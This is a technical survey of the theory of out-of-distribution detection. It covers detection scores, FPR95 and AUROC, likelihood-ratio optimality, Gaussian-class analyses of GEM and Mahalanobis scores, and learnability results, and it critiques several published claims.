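# Theory of out-of-distribution detection: how the data determine what can be detected

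## What a detector does and how its errors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier assigns every input one of a fixed list of labels, even when none of them fits. Neural networks often do this with high confidence, which *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) identifies as the main difficulty of the field. A detector is a second procedure that runs on the same input and either accepts the model's answer or flags the input as OOD. Most research on detectors is empirical: researchers propose a method and report its results on a set of benchmarks. Theoretical work studies the best that any method could achieve, given the distributions of the training data and the OOD data, and which properties of those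 distributions set the limit.

Suppose an app has learned to guess people's ages from photographs of human faces labelled with ages. It will still return an age if a child holds a doll up to the camera, or if it is given a photograph of a mountain. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on nearly the same case, using a model that estimates age from face photographs. The detector has to tell real faces from the faces of dolls, drawings and animals in one test, and from pictures of objects and scenery in another.

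In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the training distribution, which has density p. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from any other distribution, with density q. A density gives the probability per unit of volume around each point. A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score assigns each input a number, with higher numbers meaning more like ID data, and the detector rejects every input whose score falls below the threshold. Rejecting an ID input is a false alarm, and accepting an OOD input is a miss. If the ID data are photos of real faces, for example, the detector might reject a real face or accept a doll. Raising the threshold increases false alarms and reduces misses.

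The designer can control only one of these error rates, the false alarm rate, which is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. To hold it to a level α, usually 5%, the designer scores ID inputs not used in training and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores exceed. This requires no OOD data. The other error rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, depends on q.

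### Scores in common use

Most scores start from quantities that a classifier already computes. A network with K classes turns an input into a vector of features, usually in the last layer before the class outputs, and then turns the features into K raw outputs called logits. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

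The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, so it depends on their overall size, which the softmax divides out. The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from the features to the nearest class mean. This distance is scaled by the class covariance, so differences count for more in directions where features vary little within a class. The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from the features to the k-th closest training example. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) uses k = 10 and first scales all feature vectors to length one.

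### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers summarise how well a score works. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives 95%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

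FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same detectors differently. Morteza and Li compare scores on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with six other image collections as OOD data. The energy score has a better FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score (33% against 37%) but a worse AUROC (0.919 against 0.932). FPR95 depends on a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use in practice.

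Researchers also disagree about which inputs count as "positive", so FPR95 can refer to two different error rates. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the definition above but notes that other studies set the threshold to detect 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs that this rejects.

Neither number depends on π, the share of the detector's inputs that are OOD, although π matters a great deal to a user. If a detector has an FPR95 of 9% and 100 of its 10,000 inputs are OOD, it correctly flags 91 of them and raises 495 false alarms. Fewer than one in six of its warnings are therefore correct.

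Benchmarks usually distinguish near OOD data, which closely resemble the ID data, from far OOD data, which differ from them clearly. In the age-guessing test, dolls and drawings are near and scenery is far. *DisCoPatch* (2025) follows a common benchmark in describing near OOD data as a slight change in what the images show, and far OOD data as a change in both content and visual domain. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists collections of plants and animals as near, and textures and handwritten digits as far. People assign these labels by judging what the pictures show, without first measuring a distance between p and q, so a "near" dataset may be easy to detect with a given score and a "far" one hard.

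### The best score when both densities are known

If p and q were both known, the best score would be the likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), among all tests with a given false alarm rate, the one that rejects the inputs with the lowest p(x)/q(x) misses the fewest OOD inputs.

Rejecting a small region of input space adds its ID probability to the false alarm rate and its OOD probability to the detection rate. For a given false alarm rate, the designer should therefore reject the regions with the most OOD probability per unit of ID probability first. To prove this, let R be the set of inputs that the ratio test rejects, those where p(x)/q(x) < t, and let R′ be the rejection region of a rival test with no more false alarms. Outside the overlap of the two regions, q is greater than p/t on the rest of R and at most p/t on the rest of R′. Because the rival has no more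 false alarms, the rest of R holds at least as much ID probability as the rest of R′, and so it holds at least as much OOD probability too. The rival therefore catches no more OOD inputs than the ratio test does.

The argument holds at every false alarm rate. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, the likelihood ratio therefore optimises both AUROC and FPR95, and any score that ranks inputs in the same order does equally well. The share π changes where a sensible threshold lies but does not change the order.

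The ratio does not depend on the model's own task, so the best OOD detector need not be good at predicting the model's mistakes. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they detect OOD inputs, and again by how well they find the inputs where a classifier does worse than the best possible predictor. On small photographs with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for near OOD data and 0.04 for far. The rankings for near and far OOD detection had a rank correlation of 0.92.

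### What thresholding the density assumes

In practice q is unknown. The age-guessing app may be given a photo of a doll or a mountain, an X-ray, or a screenshot, and its designer doesn't know what kinds of images will appear or how often. The designer can't prepare for every possible q either, because Fang and colleagues prove that it is impossible to learn a detector that works against every OOD distribution.

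ID data alone do not determine which inputs a detector should reject. Suppose ID inputs are single numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution N(0,1). A detector has a false alarm rate of 5% whether it rejects everything above 1.645, everything more than 1.96 from zero, or only values between −0.063 and 0.063. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, observe that infinitely many regions hold 95% of this distribution. Choosing among them requires an assumption about q.

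The usual score is the density p itself, and the detector rejects inputs where p is low. Engineers and statisticians did this long before deep learning, calling it novelty detection or one-class classification. Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* proposed a way to measure how novel a neural network's input is. According to Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), the standard approach in that literature is to estimate the region where the density of normal data exceeds a fixed level and declare everything outside it novel.

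If q is flat, meaning that it has the same value c everywhere that p puts mass, the likelihood ratio is p(x)/c and ranks inputs exactly as p does. Thresholding p is then optimal. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show this for AUROC in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Thresholding p is also optimal for any q for which p/q rises whenever p rises, such as when p is N(0,1) and q is a wider normal distribution with the same centre. Morteza and Li call the density threshold the "ideal classifier" for OOD detection, but it is optimal only when q meets this condition.

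Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) had already pointed out in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that many popular density methods make the flat assumption without stating it. Lin and Gu make the same criticism of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, which in their analysis estimate only p.

The assumption that OOD inputs have low density under p can fail badly. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) take p to be N(0,1) and q to be a much narrower normal distribution with the same centre. OOD inputs then have a higher density under p, on average, than ID inputs do. If q has a standard deviation of 0.1, a density threshold accepts almost every OOD input and has an AUROC of 0.06, far worse than guessing. The likelihood ratio rejects inputs in a narrow band around zero and reaches an AUROC of 0.94, though its FPR95 is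 still 53%. Zhang and Wischik still consider low density a reasonable sign that a single point is an outlier, but they point out that OOD data need not consist of outliers.

Whether q is flat also depends on the units. Stretching or squeezing an axis changes a density, because the same probability then occupies a different volume. For example, a q that is flat over the brightness of a pixel is not flat over the logarithm of brightness. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable invertible change of coordinates turns p itself into a uniform distribution, so every input has the same density and the score can't distinguish between them. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because the change multiplies p and q by the same factor at each point.

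One remedy is to estimate q from stand-in data. Lin and Gu used Wikipedia text for this when detecting OOD requests to dialogue systems. They subtracted half of an input's distance to the Wikipedia text from its distance to the training data. This lowered FPR95 from 13.5% to 9.9% on CLINC150, a benchmark of general requests. On Banking77, a set of banking queries from which they withheld some classes as OOD data, FPR95 fell only from 42% to 40%, probably because Wikipedia text is a poor stand-in for unfamiliar banking queries.

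### A limit on every detector, and an example

Even full knowledge of q does not remove all errors if p and q overlap, that is, if both put mass on the same region. Let A be the region that a detector accepts. Its false alarm rate is 1 − p(A), where p(A) is the ID probability of A, and its miss rate is q(A). The two add up to

1 − [p(A) − q(A)].

The largest value that p(A) − q(A) can take over all regions is the total variation distance between p and q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. So for any detector whatever,

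false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance.

A detector reaches the bound by accepting exactly the inputs where p exceeds q. Steinwart and colleagues' formula for the smallest possible classification error gives the same bound when both kinds of error have equal weight.

Suppose ID inputs come from N(0,1) and OOD inputs from N(s,1), the same bell curve shifted to the right by s. The likelihood ratio is exp(s²/2 − sx), which falls as x grows, so the best test rejects large x. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it rejects inputs above 1.645 and misses OOD inputs below that point. A density threshold with the same false alarm rate rejects inputs below −1.96 and above 1.96, because the ID density is low on both sides.

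| Shift s | FPR95, likelihood ratio | FPR95, density | AUROC, likelihood ratio | AUROC, density | Least possible sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 83% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 62% |
| 2 | 36% | 48% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 32% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 13% |

At s = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, even the best possible detector misses 74% of OOD inputs, because the two curves largely overlap. The false alarm and miss rates always add up to at least 62%. A cut halfway between the means reaches this minimum, with both rates at 31%, but few users would tolerate that many false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this bound implies only that the detector misses at least 57% of OOD inputs, compared with the actual 74%. The bound is nearly exact at s = 3, where it gives 8.4% and the best detector misses 8.8%.

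The difference between the two FPR95 columns is how much the error rises when the direction of the shift is unknown. If OOD inputs are equally likely to come from N(s,1) and N(−s,1), the likelihood ratio depends only on the distance of x from zero, and the density threshold becomes the optimal test. Its FPR95 values of 83% and 15% are then the lowest any detector can achieve.

A designer who correctly guesses the direction of the shift can recover those 6 to 12 percentage points, but a wrong guess makes the detector accept more OOD data. If the designer expects a shift to the right and cuts at 1.645, but the OOD data lie one unit to the left, the detector accepts 99.6% of them. If they lie three units to the left, it accepts practically all of them, while the density threshold would accept 15%.

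## Gaussian classes: the effect of distance, dimension and number of classes

Morteza and Li study a case simple enough for exact calculation, in which each ID class follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution and all classes share the same covariance. The Mahalanobis score is based on the same assumption. Under this assumption, they can write down the ID density, compare it with commonly used scores, and vary three properties of the data separately: the distance r between the ID and OOD means, the dimension d, and the number of classes K.

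### How the common scores relate to the density

Suppose there are K equally common classes and class i has the distribution N(μ_i, Σ). The mean μ_i is a vector with d entries, and the covariance matrix Σ describes the spread around it. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input x to the mean of class i is

m_i(x) = (x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_i).

If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance. Up to a constant factor, the ID density is the sum over all classes of exp(−½m_i(x)). By Bayes' rule, the probability that x belongs to class i is that class's share of the sum:

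P(class i | x) = exp(−½m_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(−½m_j(x)).

This is the softmax of the logits −½m_i(x), so a network with these logits would be the best possible classifier. It would not necessarily be a good detector, because MSP is the largest of the K shares, and the size of the sum can't be determined from a share.

Morteza and Li illustrate this with two classes on a line, with means at 2 and −2 and variance 1. MSP is then 1/(1 + exp(−4|x|)). It equals 0.5 at x = 0, is within about a ten-millionth of 1 at x = 4, and keeps rising beyond that. The density at x = 10 is about 10¹³ times lower than at x = 0, yet MSP ranks x = 10 as far more like ID data. With a false alarm rate of 5%, MSP rejects only inputs between −0.43 and 0.43. A density threshold with the same false alarm rate rejects only inputs more than 3.65 from zero, so the two detectors never reject the same input.

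The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class mean, so it keeps only the largest term of the sum. In the example, x = 0 and x = 4 both lie two units from the nearest mean and get the same score, although the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute there. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) presents a theorem that the Mahalanobis score is a monotone transformation of the density, and therefore optimal against uniform OOD data. This is true with one class, but these two points are a counterexample with two classes. The error is limited, however, because the logarithm of a sum of K positive terms exceeds the logarithm of its largest term by at most log K, which is 4.6 for 100 classes.

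The energy score has a different problem, because it depends on the overall size of the logits. Expanding the square gives

−½m_i(x) = −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_iᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μ_iᵀΣ⁻¹μ_i.

The term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every class, so a classifier can leave it out without changing its predictions. The remaining logits are linear in x, which is what the last layer of a network computes. In the one-dimensional example, they are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. With these logits, the energy score grows without limit as x moves away from zero in either direction, and it ranks inputs exactly as MSP does.

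Morteza and Li's own score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), restores the missing term:

GEM(x) = log Σ_j exp(−½m_j(x)).

This equals log p(x) plus a constant, so GEM ranks inputs in the same order as the density does. If some classes are more common than others, each term needs a weight equal to the class's share of the data. To apply GEM to a neural network, Morteza and Li use the network's features as x and estimate the class means and shared covariance from the training examples.

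They call the other three scores suboptimal because those scores don't follow the density. But thresholding the density is optimal only for some OOD distributions. Up to a constant, the energy score with linear logits is log p(x) without the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x. That term is the log density of N(0, Σ), also up to a constant, so leaving it out amounts to dividing p by this density. The energy score is therefore a log likelihood ratio plus a constant, and it is the best possible score when OOD inputs come from N(0, Σ).

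In the one-dimensional example, suppose OOD inputs come from N(0,1), midway between the classes. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the energy score misses 67% of them and GEM misses 99.97%. If the OOD inputs come from N(10,1) instead, GEM detects practically all of them and the energy score detects none.

### The theorem and the simulations

Morteza and Li's theorem concerns OOD inputs from N(μ_out, Σ), a Gaussian with the same covariance as the ID classes. It uses GEM without the logarithm, S(x) = Σ_i exp(−½m_i(x)), which lies between 0 and K. Let a_i be half the Mahalanobis distance between μ_i and μ_out. The theorem gives two bounds:

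mean of S over OOD inputs ≤ Σ_i [P(an OOD input lies more than a_i from μ_out) + exp(−½a_i²)]

mean of S over ID inputs − mean of S over OOD inputs ≤ Σ_i a_i.

The bound on the mean OOD score follows from considering, for each class i, a ball around μ_out that reaches halfway to μ_i. Any input inside the ball is at least a_i from μ_i, so class i adds at most exp(−½a_i²) to its score. For an input outside the ball, class i adds at most 1. For the bound on the difference, Morteza and Li use the total variation distance between the ID and OOD distributions, which cannot exceed the average of the a_i. The bound on the mean OOD score goes to zero as μ_out moves far from every class mean, while the bound on the difference goes to zero if μ_out coincides with all of them.

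For the number of classes, they take Σ to be the identity matrix and centre the OOD data at the origin. The K class means lie at distance r from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions, so any two of them are √2·r apart. Let A(g) be the mean of exp(−½‖x − v‖²) when x comes from a Gaussian centred at distance g from v. Their Proposition 2 states that the mean of S over ID inputs exceeds its mean over OOD inputs by

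D = A(0) − A(r) + (K − 1)[A(√2·r) − A(r)].

A falls as the distance grows, so the expression in square brackets is negative and D shrinks as K rises. Morteza and Li conclude that more classes make detection harder.

They then simulate this arrangement with 20,000 ID samples and average the results over five runs. FPR95 falls as r grows. With r fixed at 10, it rises as d increases from 100 to 1,000. With r = 10 and d = 512, it also rises as K increases from 10 to 100. They present these results as confirming the theory.

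### Whether the theory explains the simulations

The simulations move in the predicted direction, but the theorem cannot explain the error rates. It bounds a difference between mean scores, whereas FPR95 depends on how many OOD inputs score above a cut-off. At r = 10 and d = 512, its bounds are also too loose to rule anything out. Each a_i is 5, while OOD inputs typically lie about √512 ≈ 22.6 from their own mean and almost never within 5 of it. The bound on the mean OOD score is therefore slightly more than K, the largest value S can take. The bound on the difference is 5K, although the difference cannot exceed K. The bound on the mean OOD score falls below K/2 only when r exceeds about 45, where GEM already detects almost every OOD input.

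Proposition 2 is exact, but the effect it describes is negligible here. For Gaussians with identity covariance, A(g) = 2^(−d/2)·exp(−g²/4). At r = 10, raising K from 10 to 100 lowers D by about one part in a billion. The simulated error rate rises far more than that, so the change in D can't be the cause.

FPR95 can be calculated directly, for example for one class at r = 10 and d = 512. The squared distance of an ID input from the class mean is a sum of 512 squared standard normal variables, so it has mean 512 and standard deviation 32. With a cut-off of 566, the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. For OOD inputs, the squared distance from the class mean has mean 512 + r² = 612 and standard deviation 38. The cut-off is about 1.2 standard deviations below this mean, so the detector accepts 11% of OOD inputs.

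| Number of classes K | Dimension d | FPR95 of GEM at r = 10 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 512 | 11% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 31% |
| 10 | 512 | 32% |
| 100 | 512 | 55% |

At a fixed distance r, detection gets harder as the dimension d grows because the squared distances vary more around their averages. This random variation grows roughly as √(2d), since every added direction contributes noise and no information, while the difference between the ID and OOD averages stays at r² = 100. To keep FPR95 constant as d increases, r must therefore grow roughly as the fourth root of d. Morteza and Li instead attribute the effect of dimension to OOD inputs landing farther from their own mean as d grows, but ID inputs move away from their class means by just as much.

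More classes make OOD inputs harder to detect, because the detector accepts any input that is close enough to one of the class means. The squared distance from an OOD input x to the mean of class i is ‖x‖² + r² − 2r·z_i, where z_i is the input's coordinate in the direction of that mean and follows a standard normal distribution. With 10 classes, the largest coordinate averages 1.54, which lowers the average squared distance to the nearest mean by 2 × 10 × 1.54 ≈ 31, from 612 to 581. With 100 classes, the largest coordinate averages 2.51, and the average squared distance falls to 562. This is below the cut-off of 566, so the detector accepts more than half of the OOD inputs.

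A test that knows the OOD mean has no such difficulty with dimension. The term −½‖x‖², which contains the noise from all d directions, appears in both log p(x) and log q(x), so it cancels in the likelihood ratio. For one class, only the coordinate along the line between the two means remains, and for any d the problem is to tell N(0,1) from N(r,1), as in the previous section. At r = 3 the best test misses 9% of OOD inputs, even in a thousand dimensions. At r = 10 it misses about 3 in 10¹⁷, and with 100 classes it still misses fewer than one in 10¹⁴.

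In this simulation the best test is the energy score with linear logits, because the OOD data are centred at the origin. MSP, if computed without rounding errors, also misses fewer than one OOD input in a billion, because the OOD inputs lie about equally far from all the classes, where a classifier is least certain. So two scores that Morteza and Li call suboptimal do far better than GEM in the simulation they use to test it. The rise in FPR95 with d and K is a weakness of thresholding the density when the OOD data differ in only a few directions.

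### Cancelling the noise without knowing the OOD mean

A designer who doesn't know the OOD mean can still cancel much of this noise. In 2021 Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis score, which measures how much closer an input is to its nearest class than to a single background Gaussian fitted to all the ID data, ignoring the labels. In directions where the classes don't differ, the class covariance and the background covariance are the same, so the two distances cancel.

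In the simulated arrangement, the relative score almost completely solves the problem. With exact means and covariances, r = 10 and either 10 or 100 classes, it misses fewer than one OOD input in a million, and its error does not depend on d.

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) explains what the background Gaussian assumes about OOD data. It starts from a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model of clusters that always leaves some probability for an unseen cluster. The probability that a new input belongs to a known class is proportional to the class's size times the class's density at that input. The probability that it belongs to an unseen class is proportional to a constant times the density of a typical new class at that input, assuming that new class means are scattered like the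 known ones.

They prove that the log-odds of belonging to a known class equal half the relative Mahalanobis score, up to a constant and an error of about log K. The proof requires plenty of data per class, a shared covariance, and class means that are widely spread compared with the variation within a class. The background Gaussian is therefore a guess at q. It fits unfamiliar classes of the same general kind as the training classes, but there is less reason to expect it to fit corrupted images.

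The benefit in real networks varies. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, Linderman and colleagues report that the relative score raises AUROC for near OOD data from 0.59 to 0.80. On ImageNet the increase is only from 0.79 to 0.80, and for far OOD data there is no appreciable change. Based on the simulation, one would expect near-perfect detection in all of these cases, so uninformative directions are probably only part of what makes detection hard in real features.

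### GEM on real images

Morteza and Li's 2021 comparison of scores on CIFAR-10 also included GEM, and they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with the same six collections of OOD images. On CIFAR-100, GEM had an FPR95 of 57.03%, compared with 73.60% for the energy score and 80.41% for MSP. They emphasise the 16.57-point improvement over the energy score, but the older Mahalanobis score reached 57.01%. GEM sums over the classes, while the Mahalanobis score takes the nearest one, and this made no practical difference, as the small gap between the two formulas would suggest.

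Averaged over the OOD collections, GEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 37.21%, again almost the same as the Mahalanobis score's and higher than the energy score's 33.01%. GEM and the energy score differed much more on individual collections. The energy score missed 53% of the textures and GEM 15%, but on cropped scenes from the LSUN collection the energy score missed 8% and GEM 39%. A score's success depends on where the OOD features lie, as in the one-dimensional example.

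Morteza and Li also cite the higher error on CIFAR-100 as support for the effect of K. GEM's 37% and 57% are close to the 32% and 55% calculated above for 10 and 100 classes, but this is probably a coincidence, because they chose r = 10 for the simulation and did not measure it in these networks. The two networks also differ in accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 5% of its ID test images and the CIFAR-100 network 24%. Features that separate the known classes poorly may well separate OOD images poorly too.

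### Where real features depart from the model

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why the Mahalanobis score works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. It checks the score's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

If a class were Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, its feature vectors would all have nearly the same length, for the same reason that the squared distances above cluster around d. In the SwinV2-B network, the lengths vary much more, both within classes and between them. Müller and Hein also measure how far the variance of each class departs from the shared covariance, where 0 means perfect agreement. The departure is 0.26 for SwinV2-B but only 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with the augreg recipe, and the Mahalanobis score works well on that transformer.

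This variation causes errors because, in SwinV2-B, shorter feature vectors lie closer to the class means in Mahalanobis distance, whether the input is ID or OOD. Many OOD images produce short vectors, so the detector accepts them. Plain black or single-coloured images also tend to produce weak activations and short vectors, so the score can miss images that any person would recognise as out of place. Müller and Hein tried 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. On SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score accepted at least 10% of the images for 10 of the 17 kinds.

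The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each test input. For SwinV2-B, this reduces the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and the number of failed synthetic tests from 10 to none. On NINCO, a set of OOD images checked to exclude ImageNet's own classes, FPR95 falls from 58.2% to 31.3%. It falls from 42.5% to 34.9% on average over 44 networks and five OOD collections, and from 52.5% to 44.1% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and eight networks.

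Normalising made detection worse on three of the 44 ImageNet networks. Two were augreg transformers, where FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. Their feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so there was little to correct. This supports Müller and Hein's explanation, since normalising helps most where the model's assumptions fail most clearly.

The unnormalised Mahalanobis score can still fail badly on data other than photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests detectors on altered recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The Mahalanobis score does better than scores based on the network's predictions when the recordings have been resampled or their channels shuffled, but it does worse than chance when a high-pass filter has removed the slow part of the signal. The filter might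 shrink the features, much as a blank image does, and so bring them closer to the class means.

### Separate covariances and other families of densities

Another possible remedy is to give each class its own covariance. Linderman and colleagues compared the covariances of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the features of a vision transformer and found larger differences than sampling variation would produce. Some classes also varied more than average in nearly every direction, and others less.

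But a separate covariance matrix for 768 features has about 295,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has only around a thousand training images per class. Linderman and colleagues therefore estimate the matrices jointly, pulling each one towards the average. Even so, the full matrices gave an AUROC of only 0.71 for near OOD data on ImageNet, compared with 0.80 for the relative Mahalanobis score. A simpler version, which keeps only the variance of each feature and adds one scale factor per class, reached 0.81, but it did slightly worse than the relative score on far OOD data (0.91 against 0.93). On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the full matrices gave the best results, though by only about one point. Assuming a shared covariance is inaccurate, but it often works better than estimating a thousand separate covariances from too little data.

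Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConjNorm*, replace the Gaussian with the exponential family, a broad set of distributions that includes it. A theorem lets them write the density of each class as exp(−D(x, μ_i) − g(x)), where D measures distance from the class mean and the choice of D fixes g. They consider distances built from a norm with an adjustable exponent p. At p = 2 the distance is half the ordinary squared distance, which corresponds to a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Detection worked best with p between 2 and 3.

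On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, their method had an FPR95 of 28.27%, compared with 49.31% for GEM and 55.37% for the Mahalanobis score. The improvement is large, but it isn't clear that the theory is responsible. Peng and colleagues treat g(x) as a constant, although it generally depends on x unless p = 2. The energy score has a similar omission, and in both cases a term common to all classes still affects how inputs rank. The comparison between p = 2 and other values also tests only a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, whereas GEM estimates a full covariance. Without OOD examples, a designer can't choose p by looking for the lowest FPR95.

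Their ImageNet result is uncertain as well. The text gives an average FPR95 of 21.51%, but the table gives 37.04%, which is the correct average of its four columns. Based on the table, the method improves on the best earlier one by less than two points.

### Current scores and the role of dimension

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, generalise Müller and Hein's remedy by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β differs widely between networks and OOD collections, and is sometimes negative. They choose β from ID data alone, using two feature measurements described below.

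The table compares mean FPR95 in the two studies. Both use ImageNet as ID data and average over the same five OOD collections, but they test different sets of networks.

| Score | Müller and Hein, 44 networks | Janiak and colleagues, 12 networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 36.0% |
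| Mahalanobis with chosen β | not tested | 35.3% |

Normalising gains 7.6 points in Müller and Hein's study but only 1.2 in Janiak and colleagues'. Much of the difference is probably due to the choice of networks, since only Müller and Hein include Swin networks, where the gain is often above 10 points. Choosing β adds less than a point on average. *MahaVar* (2026) instead uses the variance of an input's distances to all the class means, assuming that training has drawn each class tightly around its mean, a pattern known as neural collapse.

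Janiak and colleagues also treat dimension more realistically than the simulations do. The length of the feature vector, d, is a poor measure of how many directions the features use, so they estimate the local dimension from how quickly the distances to an input's nearest neighbours grow. They also measure how steeply the variance within classes declines from the most variable direction to the least. Across networks, a lower product of the two measurements predicts better detection with Mahalanobis scores. This is a correlation, and they note that the product leaves out part of the relevant geometry.

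They also tested detection using only some of the directions. Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with only a few, while others required most of them. One vision transformer did best using mainly the directions in which ID features vary least. Nothing equivalent happens in the simulation, because its ID data vary equally in every direction within a class and all the information about OOD inputs lies along the class means. In a real network, an added direction may contribute noise, or it may be one in which OOD features vary much more than ID features.

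## Why no detector can be learned for every possible OOD distribution

In the one-dimensional example with classes at 2 and −2, GEM missed nearly all OOD inputs from N(0,1), and the energy score missed all those from N(10,1). Every useful detector can fail this way, because it must accept some region of input space and will miss every OOD input from a distribution that puts all its mass in that region.

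This rules out a detector with a low error rate against every q, but it does not rule out learning. When p and q overlap, even the best detector makes errors, and an algorithm that nearly matched it would still be useful. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether an algorithm that receives only ID samples can approach the lowest achievable error. In 2024, Fang and colleagues extended the theory from error rates to AUROC.

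### Domains, hypotheses and learnability

A domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD, mixed in the proportion 1 − π to π. A domain space is the set of domains an algorithm has to handle. A hypothesis is a function that assigns each input either one of the K class labels or an extra label meaning OOD. The hypothesis space contains the functions available to the algorithm, such as all the functions a network of a given size can compute.

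The risk of a hypothesis is its average error over the mixture:

risk = (1 − π) × ID error + π × OOD error.

The OOD error is the miss rate. With one class, the ID error is the false alarm rate, and with several classes it also counts ID inputs given the wrong class label.

Detection is learnable under risk if some algorithm's expected risk after n ID samples exceeds the lowest risk in the hypothesis space by at most ε(n), which goes to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every domain in the domain space. Fang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnability, the standard definition in learning theory. Learnability under AUROC is similar, except that ε(n) limits how far the algorithm's AUROC falls below the best available.

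Nobody can estimate π from ID samples, so Fang and colleagues focus on domain spaces that contain each pair of distributions with every share π in [0, 1). For a given pair, the training data look the same whatever the value of π, so a single output must be close to optimal for every value. This difficulty does not arise for AUROC, which does not depend on π.

### The linear condition

Suppose there is one ID class, with ID inputs uniform on [0,2] and OOD inputs uniform on [1,3], and let π be the probability that an input is OOD. Accepting everything gives zero ID error, and rejecting everything gives zero OOD error, but no rule achieves both because half of each distribution lies in [1,2]. The best rule accepts inputs below 1 and rejects those above 2. For inputs in [1,2], accepting adds π/2 to the risk, while rejecting adds (1 − π)/2. The lowest possible risk is the smaller of these two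 values, which is 0.25 at π = 0.5.

Whether to accept [1,2] thus depends on whether π is below or above one half, and ID samples carry no information about π. An algorithm that compromises by accepting half of [1,2] has a risk of 0.25 for every π. This is optimal at π = 0.5 but 0.25 too high at π = 0, where accepting everything has zero risk. Any other compromise is worse either at π = 0 or as π approaches 1, so no amount of ID data reduces the worst-case excess risk below 0.25.

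Fang and colleagues' linear condition excludes such cases. It requires that, for every π,

lowest risk = (1 − π) × lowest ID error + π × lowest OOD error.

To see why this condition is necessary, let a_n and b_n be the expected ID and OOD errors of an algorithm's output after n samples. Neither depends on π, because the samples don't. The expected risk, (1 − π)a_n + πb_n, is therefore a straight line in π. If detection is learnable, these lines approach the lowest risk at every π as n grows. A limit of straight lines is also a straight line, so the lowest risk must be linear in π. In the example, the lowest risk would have to be zero everywhere, but it rises to 0.25 in the middle.

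The condition holds exactly when, for any tolerance, a single hypothesis comes within that tolerance of both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error. If the domain space contains only one pair of distributions, the condition is also sufficient for learnability. Fang and colleagues prove this with an algorithm that ignores the training data and outputs such a hypothesis.

The dependence on π comes from measuring error by risk. A user who fixes the false alarm rate at 5% doesn't need to know π. In the example, the best detector at that rate rejects everything above 2 and a tenth of [1,2], so it misses 45% of OOD inputs. The best AUROC is 0.875.

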